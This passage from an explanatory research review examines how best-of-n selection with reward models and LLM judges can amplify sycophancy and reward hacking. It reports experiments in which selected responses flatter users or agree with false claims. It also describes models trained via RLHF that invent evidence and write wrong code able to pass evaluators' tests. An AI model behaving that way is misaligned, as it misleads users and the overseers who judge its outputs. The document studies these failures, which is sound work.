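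Overoptimisation is worse than this, because true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as true quality. They used most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled to train smaller scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with the small scorers and graded the winners with the large one.

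For best-of-n selection, the gain in true quality followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The coefficient α describes how quickly selection improves responses at first, and β how strongly the improvement later reverses. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from results with up to 1,000 candidates and tested its prediction for pools of up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a higher α and a lower β, so selecting with them gave better responses at the peak and lost less quality beyond it.

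True quality declines slowly as n grows past the peak. If it peaked at 64 candidates, the same curve would give 87 per cent of the peak gain at 1,000 candidates, and the gain would disappear only at about 900,000. With a good scorer and the pool sizes practical for a chatbot, this kind of overoptimisation may be mild. With a poor scorer, true quality can peak at a much smaller n.

Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary noise cannot explain the decline, for the reason given above. They attribute it mainly to scores that stop tracking quality outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a scorer may learn to reward length without limit. A large pool then contains answers longer than any in the training data, and the scorer ranks them first although the extra length no longer helps. A scorer trained on mildly warm replies could likewise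 overrate a gushing one. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not isolate it.

Nor does a low average error rule out the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from scorer error can grow roughly as

$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error over the base model's responses. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, and the scorer is perfect except for one response in a thousand, which is worthless but gets the top score. The average squared error is just 0.001. A pool of sixteen contains such a response 1.6 per cent of the time, and a pool of a thousand 63 per cent of the time. Selection searches for high scores, so it finds rare mistakes that a random test sample would probably miss. Huang and colleagues also observed the rise and fall on grade-school mathematics problems, where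 the accuracy of responses chosen by an OpenAssistant reward model first improved with n and then declined.

More training data delays the decline, with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models, pools of up to 8,192 candidates and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced human judges. The highest true quality that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest scorer, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, although a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent.

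On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000, and another improvement of the same size would take about 15 million. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of the labels to add noise. A company with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore be able to select more strongly than one with a few thousand paid comparisons, if its ratings measure the right thing.

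### Rise, fall and the four possible cases

In a simple test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a scorer that matched true quality everywhere except at the very top, where they reversed the relationship. True quality first rose with n and then fell. They also give a theorem about the possible shapes of such curves. It holds that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point, which leaves four cases:

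| Case | Lower scores | Highest scores | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Quality rises with score | Quality rises with score | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Quality rises with score | Quality falls with score | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Quality falls with score | Quality rises with score | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls with score | Quality falls with score | Falls |

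If quality means correcting the false claim, the shifted scores show immediate decline, with the chance of a correction falling from 70 per cent at n = 1 to 1 per cent at n = 64. The clustered scores show reward grokking, named after grokking, a sudden late improvement in training. The chance of a correction dips to 61 per cent at n = 3 and then rises to more than 99 per cent.

Feedback on the sonnet could easily produce reward hacking. Suppose that an approval scorer puts careless replies in the bottom 40 per cent, tactful ones in the next 50 per cent and gushing ones in the top 10 per cent. The chance that the highest-scoring of n candidates is tactful is 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ, which is 50 per cent at n = 1, 63 per cent at n = 4, 19 per cent at n = 16 and 0.1 per cent at n = 64. A developer who tested only one and four candidates would conclude that the scorer improves feedback, which is true at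 four candidates but not at 16 or 64.

Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose that responses are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good one rises from 41 per cent at n = 1 to 63 per cent at n = 3, falls to 29 per cent at n = 25, and rises again to 87 per cent at n = 200. The average quality of the selected response can change direction no more often than quality itself does as the score increases, so the theorem's conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once.

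The exception matters for a scorer with several biases. It might rank gushing replies above tactful ones, and a few exceptionally insightful replies above both. Quality would then fall as n grows and recover at larger n, so the first peak a developer finds when tuning n may not be the highest. The turning point can also lie below n = 1, which is smaller than any real pool. Reward hacking then appears as a decline in quality from the first extra candidate.

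### When the scorer is right about users

The winner's curse requires a scorer that makes mistakes, but the reweighting formula also applies to a perfect scorer. Suppose the shifted scores match users' approval exactly, so that agreement does add 0.2 to it. Every increase in n then raises users' average approval, and there is no overoptimisation if approval is the goal. But the share of users who are told that their claim is false still drops from 70 per cent to 1 per cent. Users and the scorer share the bias towards agreement, and best-of-n amplifies it because the scorer predicts approval accurately.

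If users preferred the corrections and the scorer had misjudged them, user approval would fall as n grew. A company could detect this scorer error in a live test by comparing thumbs ratings or return visits at different pool sizes. But if users shared the scorer's bias, the results would look like an improvement, so Chai's longer conversations at larger pool sizes do not rule out a shared bias.

The curve measured by Gao and colleagues has the same limitation, as they acknowledge. Their experiments treated a large reward model's scores as true quality, so they could show only how the small scorers departed from those scores. They left out another source of overoptimisation, the difference between the labels people give and what they want. If the large model itself gave flattery high scores, a small scorer that selected flattery would have looked accurate.

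Shapira and colleagues show how a scorer that learns people's preferences perfectly also learns their shared bias. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the scorer has unlimited data, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which people prefer the agreeing one. If people choose agreement 55 per cent of the time in every such pair, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

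The effect of a 0.20 gap depends on how widely the scores vary for other reasons. Suppose again that 30 per cent of candidates agree, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, because candidates differ greatly in clarity or usefulness, best-of-64 raises agreement to about 40 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.2, because they are otherwise much alike, it raises agreement to about 82 per cent. A mild human preference can therefore determine most selections when the candidates are otherwise similar, which may be common when a base model writes many comments on the same poem.

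Real scorers are trained on limited data, and people's choices don't always fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four responses where people lean towards agreement by the log-odds measure, yet the best-fitting scorer gives agreement a lower average score. The bias observed in a scorer can therefore be larger or smaller than the human bias, or run in the opposite direction. To tell how much of the bias on a given set of prompts comes from users and how much from the scorer, researchers would need users' own judgements of the scorer's top-ranked responses and an independent check of whether those responses are accurate.

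## Does stronger selection make responses more sycophantic in experiments?

The effect depends on the kind of sycophancy. In two experiments, larger candidate pools made feedback on a text depend more on whether the user liked the text. But in one of these, larger pools made the model less likely to accept a wrong answer or repeat the user's mistake. In a third experiment, on factual questions, sycophancy rose with pool size on some prompts and fell on others.

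### Feedback on arguments and poems

Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. The Claude 2 preference model then picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. The base model and prompts stayed the same, so any trend comes from the selection.

To measure biased feedback, the researchers compared comments on the same argument when the user liked it, disliked it or, in a neutral request, gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether each comment was more positive than the one on the neutral request. The result is a gap between two frequencies:

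$$\text{gap} = P(\text{more positive than neutral} \mid \text{user likes it}) - P(\text{more positive than neutral} \mid \text{user dislikes it})$$

A model that ignores the user's taste has a gap near zero, and one that follows it completely has a gap of 100 points. The gap rose with n, which is why Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, chose this form of sycophancy for their own test. They had the open model OpenChat-3.5 comment on 300 poems, and selected among up to 32 comments with UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. The gap between liked and disliked poems again widened as n grew. (It shrank when they added a penalty for sycophancy to the score, a remedy that a later section covers.)

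The effect appeared with two base models, two scorers and two kinds of text. But Papadatos and Freedman picked a form of sycophancy they already expected to rise, so their result confirms the effect on feedback but doesn't show whether other forms rise too.

The gap can also widen when the scorer doesn't reward agreement. Suppose that the warmth of comments follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the base model's comments are on average one unit warmer when the user likes the poem than when the user dislikes it. A scorer that rewards only warmth, regardless of the user's opinion, will pick the warmest comment in every pool. The warmest of 32 comments varies much less than a single random comment, so the liked poem gets the warmer comment more reliably. The gap rises from about 52 points at n = 1 to about 85 at n = 32. Users receive more tailored feedback, but the tailoring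 comes from the base model, and selection only makes it more consistent.

The gap also does not measure whether praise is deserved. If a scorer chose the gushing response to the four-line sonnet for every user, including those who said they disliked the poem, the comments would all be about equally positive and the gap would be close to zero. The gap would widen if the model became harsher about poems that users dislike without becoming kinder about the rest.

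### Wrong answers and repeated mistakes

Sharma and colleagues measured two other forms of sycophancy in the same experiment, and both fell as n rose:

- **Biased answers:** the user asks a factual question and adds a weak opinion, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer and "but I'm really not sure". The measure is how much such hints change the model's accuracy compared with the plain question.
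- **Repeated mistakes:** the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. One prompt attributes John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. A response counts as sycophantic if it names the wrong poet and never mentions the right one.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the results differ because agreement is only one of several things the preference model rewards. Truthfulness is another, so a correct answer has an advantage over a wrong one that the user suggested. Comments on an argument seldom contain a fact that settles which comment is better, so tone may count for more. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

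A scorer can be biased even if selecting with it reduces sycophancy. The researchers also ran the selection with a modified scorer. It used the same preference model and the same candidates, but each conversation began with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The modified scorer consistently picked less sycophantic responses. The ordinary scorer had therefore passed over better candidates, which the same preference model could identify once the exchange was added.

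In a harder test on the 266 misconceptions described earlier, the researchers told Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception and used the Claude 2 preference model to choose one. Claude 2 then checked whether the chosen response refuted the misconception. Selection made the responses more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75 per cent of the chosen responses were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25 per cent for an oracle, an ideal scorer that always ranks a truthful response first.

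The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 responses in the pool is truthful, which happened for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions. For about another half, the pool contained a truthful response, but the preference model chose a sycophantic one.

Truthful responses were probably rare in these pools, so that result doesn't necessarily show a strong preference for sycophancy. If one response in a thousand refutes the misconception, a pool of 4,096 holds about four of them, and one of the four has to outscore more than 4,000 others to be selected. A scorer with no preference would select a truthful response 0.1 per cent of the time. The preference model may therefore have tended to score truthful responses higher, even though the top-scoring response in such a large pool was usually a persuasive falsehood.

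### Opposite movements under the same scorer

The measures above are averages over many prompts, but Shapira and colleagues calculated the reward gap for each prompt. They took questions from public benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge, and added pressure from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In others, the user replies to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

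For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses. The responses written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

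The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n selection with a different base model, a version of Llama 3 without preference training. The share of selected responses that agreed with the user rose with n on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The sign of the average gap predicted the direction for each group as a whole, though the theorem in the previous section implies that it need not do so at large n. Patterns like the clustered scores were therefore not common enough to reverse the result.

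The test is less independent than it looks, because the same reward model measured the gap and made the selection. It shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. The instruction for agreeing responses was not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so those responses probably sounded more certain, and many scorers reward certainty. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd tests of false belief. One of the three examples they sampled at random asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

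Still, dividing the results by prompt shows how an average can mislead. Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time on every prompt. Agreeing with the claim adds 0.2 to the score on 35 per cent of prompts, as in the previous section's shifted scores, and correcting it adds 0.2 on the other 65 per cent.

| Chance that the selected response agrees | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
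|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where agreement scores higher | 30% | 45% | 74% | 99% |
| Prompts where correction scores higher | 30% | 16% | 3% | almost 0% |
| All prompts | 30% | 27% | 28% | 35% |

With selection, users in the first group almost always hear that their false claim is true, while users in the second group almost never do. A developer who looked only at the last row would miss this and conclude that selection hardly matters.

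As n grows, the overall rate in this example approaches 35 per cent, the share of prompts where agreement scores higher, regardless of the base model's rate. The same scorer would therefore reduce sycophancy in a base model that agrees 60 per cent of the time and increase it in one that agrees 10 per cent. Two teams could test the same scorer on the same prompts and report opposite effects because they used different base models.

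### How sycophantic the candidates already are

Selection may have helped in Sharma's test with 4,096 responses partly because the model was told to agree with misconceptions. Such a model starts near the maximum rate of sycophancy, so almost any scorer that gives some credit to truth will lower it.

Ordinary base models can also be highly sycophantic before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After learning from example conversations but before preference training, the models took the user's side on 80 to 92 per cent of questions about politics, philosophy and language research. On mathematical and medical questions, where the user disputed a correct answer, they scored between 51 and 61 per cent on a measure of how often models switch to a wrong one.

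Rates this high limit what a reranker can do. The smallest model, SmolLM3, agreed with the user on 91.8 per cent of the opinion questions. If that rate applied equally to every question, a pool of four would contain nothing but agreement 71 per cent of the time, and a pool of 32 would do so 6 per cent of the time. In practice the rate surely varies, so on some questions even a large pool may offer no alternative. (Agreement with an opinion is not always a fault, so these figures overstate how often a correction is needed.)

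Giving the chatbot information about the user also changes the pool of responses. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The best-of-n experiments described here used short prompts without such profiles, so the pool may be more sycophantic when a chatbot has a memory of its users.

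The effect of stronger selection may also depend on the topic. The experiments covered factual questions and comments on short texts but not personal conflicts, although Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most on false moral and personal claims. A scorer trained on such votes might reduce agreement with wrong answers about history and increase it in advice about a quarrel with a friend.

### Newer judges and reward models

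The scorers in these experiments are old by current standards, or small. Most tests of newer scorers either don't vary n or don't measure sycophancy.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) come closest to testing this in *BrokenMath*, which compares one candidate response with four. They altered 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of something false. A response counted as sycophantic if it "proved" the statement without noticing that it was false. For each of two Qwen models, they drew four responses to each problem and had the same model judge them in a knockout tournament.

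| Model | Sycophantic at n = 1 | Sycophantic at n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 55.6% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 65.1% | 56.5% |

Selection helped both models, but much less than it could have. For the smaller one, a perfect judge would have cut the rate to about 43 per cent, so the actual judge achieved less than half the possible gain. Petrov and colleagues conclude that LLM judges often prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones. Lack of skill could produce the same result, because a model that fails to detect a false theorem when writing a proof may well miss it again when judging one. Consistent with this, the larger model accepted false versions of proof problems 83.5 per cent of the time when it could not solve the original and 55.6 per cent of the time when it could.

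In a second test, Petrov and colleagues drew 16 responses, asked the model to rate its confidence in each numerically, and returned the most confident one, which reduced sycophancy little or not at all. Choosing the least confident response lowered the sycophancy rate by 6.4 points for the larger model, perhaps because a model that partly detects a false premise reports lower confidence in its proof. A system that favours confidence would reject those responses.

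Other work suggests that the type of scorer affects the outcome. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They wrote two versions of a response to each question, one with more agreement and flattery. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models from the Skywork data collection chose it at a similar rate, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

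Under the two-candidate formula in the previous section, if half the candidates are sycophantic and a judge prefers them 80 per cent of the time, best-of-two selection will return a sycophantic response 65 per cent of the time. With a reward model that prefers them half the time, the rate will stay at 50 per cent. On this set of questions, the reward models preferred sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority of human raters on 40.6 per cent of pairs, so the similar rates do not mean that they prefer sycophancy on the same questions as people do.

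These results seem to conflict with JudgeBiasBench, where added agreement or flattery reversed only 8.1 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices. But the flattering response in JudgeBiasBench was also the worse one, while Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two versions with much the same content. A judge may seldom choose a worse answer because it is flattering, but still use flattery to decide between equally good answers.

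Fein and colleagues ran a best-of-n test on their five reward models, with 64 candidate responses for each of 512 prompts. They used it to study response length, not agreement or tone. The correlation between score and length among the candidates for a given prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

### Praise, confident tone and live reactions

None of these experiments measured how undeserved praise changed as n rose. The feedback tests come closest, but they compare comments with each other and have no standard for how much praise a text deserves. Researchers could get such a standard by applying the measure of excess praise proposed by Vennemeyer and colleagues to the responses selected at each n.

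The experiments did not measure confident tone either, but scorers' known bias against hedging implies that stronger selection would make hedged responses rarer. Suppose that 30 per cent of candidates are hedged and that the scorer ranks every unhedged response above every hedged one. A hedged response can then win only if the whole pool is hedged, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time at n = 4. The true effect should be smaller, because real scores also depend on accuracy and detail. But hedging could still largely disappear at pool sizes that are practical for chatbots, including on questions where the doubt was justified.

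The scorers in these experiments also weren't trained on thumbs, hearts or return visits from users of a live chatbot. The Claude 2 preference model and UltraRM learned from a mix of human and synthetic preferences. Shapira and colleagues chose reward models trained on human comparisons, and the Qwen judges in BrokenMath relied on prompts.

Scorers trained on live reactions could have a positive reward gap on more than 30 to 40 per cent of prompts if people prefer agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. The share could also be lower if users who receive bad advice complain or leave. Chai's tests varied n with a scorer trained on live reactions, but they measured how long people talked, not how often the chatbot agreed with them. A company that runs such tests could answer the question from its own logs by grading the responses users saw at each pool size and reporting the results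 by topic and on average.

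## How does selecting for approval differ from selecting for correctness?

A correctness checker tests whether an answer is right, so it can reject an answer that the user would have liked. If the check is exact, as when a program verifies a formal proof, a larger candidate pool can only help, because the system needs just one right answer and can discard the wrong ones. With an approval scorer, a larger pool could make the choice worse. Most correctness checkers are also inexact, and some of their failures resemble those of approval scorers.

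### The same pool with different scorers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time. With a perfect checker, the system fails only if all n candidates are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 76 per cent at n = 4 and more than 99 per cent at n = 16.

Now suppose the checker passes every right answer but also 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the candidates that pass. A candidate is right and passes with probability 0.3, and is wrong and passes with probability 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. Of the candidates that pass, 0.3/0.37 are therefore right, which is 81 per cent. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that something passes, but it does not change this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If p is the chance that a candidate is right, τ the share of right answers that pass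 and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then

$$P_n(\text{right}) = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

The fraction is the ceiling, and the part in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes. If the model gets a question right only 1 per cent of the time, the same checker has a ceiling of about 9 per cent.

In the last row of the table, an approval scorer replaces the checker. The user has suggested a wrong answer, every wrong candidate agrees with it, and agreement adds 0.2 to the score, as in the earlier example of shifted scores.

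| Chance that the selected answer is right | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker, model right 30% of the time | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| Checker that passes 10% of wrong answers, same model | 30% | 68% | 81% | 81% |
| Same imperfect checker, model right 1% of the time | 1% | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Approval scorer that favours agreement, model right 30% of the time | 30% | 16% | 3% | almost 0% |

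The third row shows accuracy rising but omits how often the system returns a wrong answer. With four candidates, usually none passes and the system can report that it has no answer. It returns a wrong answer 34 per cent of the time. With 64 candidates, at least one nearly always passes, and the system returns a wrong answer 91 per cent of the time.

### What happens to a mistake

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. The result doesn't depend on who asked for the program or what they believe about it. An approval scorer reads the user's message along with the response, so the same correction can score low after a message that states a false belief and high after a neutral question. If the scorer favours agreement, it does the most harm to mistaken users, who are the ones a correction would help. A correctness checker can develop the same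 bias if it reads the conversation. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often favoured a user's wrong suggestion on questions they otherwise scored correctly.

Anyone with an answer key can measure how often a correctness checker is wrong without consulting the user, but an approval scorer has to be measured against the user's reaction. Shapira and colleagues therefore interpret a scorer's bias toward agreement in two ways. If the scorer is meant to track objective correctness, the bias is a failure of specification, because a correctly specified checker would tell right from wrong. If the scorer was trained on people's choices, the bias reflects statistical patterns in those choices.

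The effect of extra candidates on mistakes also depends on how the system selects among them. An exact checker rejects every wrong candidate, and if none pass, that is useful information about the model. An imperfect checker lets through only the wrong answers it can't detect. With an approval scorer, the pool may well contain a response that corrects the user, but the system discards it if one that agrees with the user scores higher. The user then sees only the agreeable response, with no sign that the same model also wrote the opposite.

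### Repeated sampling with tests and proof checkers

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Coverage kept rising up to 10,000 candidates. Where software could check the answers, higher coverage meant more problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, checked by the projects' own unit tests.

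The same paper also reports results without such a check. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer for 82.9 per cent of problems with 100 candidates and 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or with a reward model improved at most from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. With 10,000 candidates, the pool contained a right answer but the system returned a wrong one on more than half of the problems.

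An incorrect program can pass its unit tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a benchmark's usual tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed because the usual tests contained only whole numbers.

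To weigh such errors, Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, −4 for a wrong program that passed, and 0 for no program. With this scoring, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing cost nothing. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. The more samples a problem needed before one passed, the more often the passing answer was wrong, and LLM judges underestimated how often this happened.

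A better base model does not remove the problem. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the usual tests rises with ability, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to detect. (A weak model's passing programs are still wrong more often, because it writes so few right ones.)

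A working proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, so it will never accept a proof of a false theorem, however many candidates are generated. In BrokenMath, where a language model judged informal proofs, the selected response "proved" a false statement more than half the time. But to use a proof checker, someone has to translate the user's question into a formal statement, and the checker cannot detect a mistake in the translation.

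### Learned checkers fail too

Most questions have no exact check, so developers train a model to predict whether an answer is right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early and influential example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They generated 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school math problems and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict the label. The labels did not depend on anyone's approval. Choosing among 100 solutions with this verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the base model thirty times larger.

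With a six-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough search finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that verifiers much smaller than the model generating the solutions were still effective. These verifiers may have relied on coarse signs of a good solution, with little real checking.

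These models are five years old, but the pattern has a general explanation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve in each group, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

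$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

If right answers have a lead of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, n* is about 270,000 and the decline will never matter in practice. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers is 1.3, n* falls to about 260, and at 1.5 it is 7. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows that a small difference in spread can change n* greatly. It also applies to approval scorers, with corrections in place of right answers.

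A checker can fail because it is noisy or because it measures the wrong thing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) separated these causes by deliberately degrading a checker. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 grade-school problems, and each version of the checker chose one solution per problem.

| Checker | Accuracy of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| None (one random answer) | 20.9% |
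| Exact | 77.2% |
| Exact, with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Exact, with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |

A majority vote without a checker reached 45.5 per cent. For the checker with 10 per cent of its verdicts reversed, the formula above would predict about 70 per cent if all the problems were equally hard. The real result is lower because many of the problems were ones the model rarely solved. The format check may be the better analogy for an approval scorer with a shared bias. It measured a real property of each response without error, but selecting by it was no better than chance.

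LLM judges make more mistakes than the 10 per cent in the worked example suggests. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93 per cent of right answers and 51 per cent of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Asking more judges barely helped, because most of them made the same mistakes. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and taking the majority of nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points at n = 64.

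Better checkers narrow the gap between producing a right answer and identifying it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines many weak checkers and reduces this gap by 14.5 per cent on average. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better selection on long tasks when a judge uses a finer scale, scores each attempt repeatedly and grades separate criteria. But Iyengar found that Weaver's combined score works better in some subjects than in others. On MATH-500, it selected right answers 86 to 93 per cent of the time, against about 81 per cent for the judges. On GPQA, it did so about 43 per cent of the time, worse than a single judge.

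Approval scorers and learned checkers thus differ in degree. Both infer quality from how a response looks, and both give some bad responses top scores. The learned checker's advantage is that its labels come from an answer key, so developers can find its errors and train against them. An exact checker is a different kind of test, because a response can't pass it just by looking right.

### Judges who can be persuaded

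A person or an LLM judge asked whether a response is correct, rather than whether they like it, may still have to go by appearances. The judge that rejected right answers because they contained a hedge made this kind of error. A lack of time or evidence can cause it, even when no one's beliefs are involved.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model optimises for such judges. It used training rather than selection, but the judge's position is the same. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

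The training rewards imitated human judgement. For the questions, the rewards came from two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, made with no time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest unit tests. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The last two columns cover cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

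| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

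Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, examined the code and found problems that the original paper does not mention. In the question task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an answer only for how its argument sounded. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, that was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 89 per cent of cases. Training under these conditions could teach the model little except how to persuade.

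They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both models the full passage, using a newer Llama model and prompting for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from about 49 per cent to more than 70. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings.

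Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with limited time also cannot check a long article, and that many companies have to cut long inputs. They had not prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They accept that what counts as unintended deception is debatable.

The criticism is convincing about the size of the effect. The paper presents its setup as standard practice, but using a judge that can't see the passage is not standard, so the question-answering results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training makes models more misleading. The programming result is better evidence because the reward came from running actual tests. About a third of the programming problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

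Across the original experiment and the repair, optimising for a judge improved accuracy when the judge could see what made an answer right, and improved persuasiveness when it couldn't. An LLM judge used for reranking has the same problem as those reward models if it has to pick the most accurate summary of a report it hasn't read, and it will probably choose whichever summary sounds best.

### Where approval is the goal

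Some requests have no correct answer to check against. If a user wants a funnier birthday message or a gentler bedtime story and the result delights them, it is hard to say how it could have failed. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists open-ended writing among the tasks that have no objective verifier that is easy to run. For a joke, an approval scorer measures the goal directly, and what looks like a bias may be the user's taste. Selecting by a rubric would replace that taste with the rubric writer's.

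Companionship is a similar case, since a user who wants company can judge better than any checker whether they got it. Selecting for accuracy could even do harm, for instance by favoring a reply that corrects a grieving user about a date.

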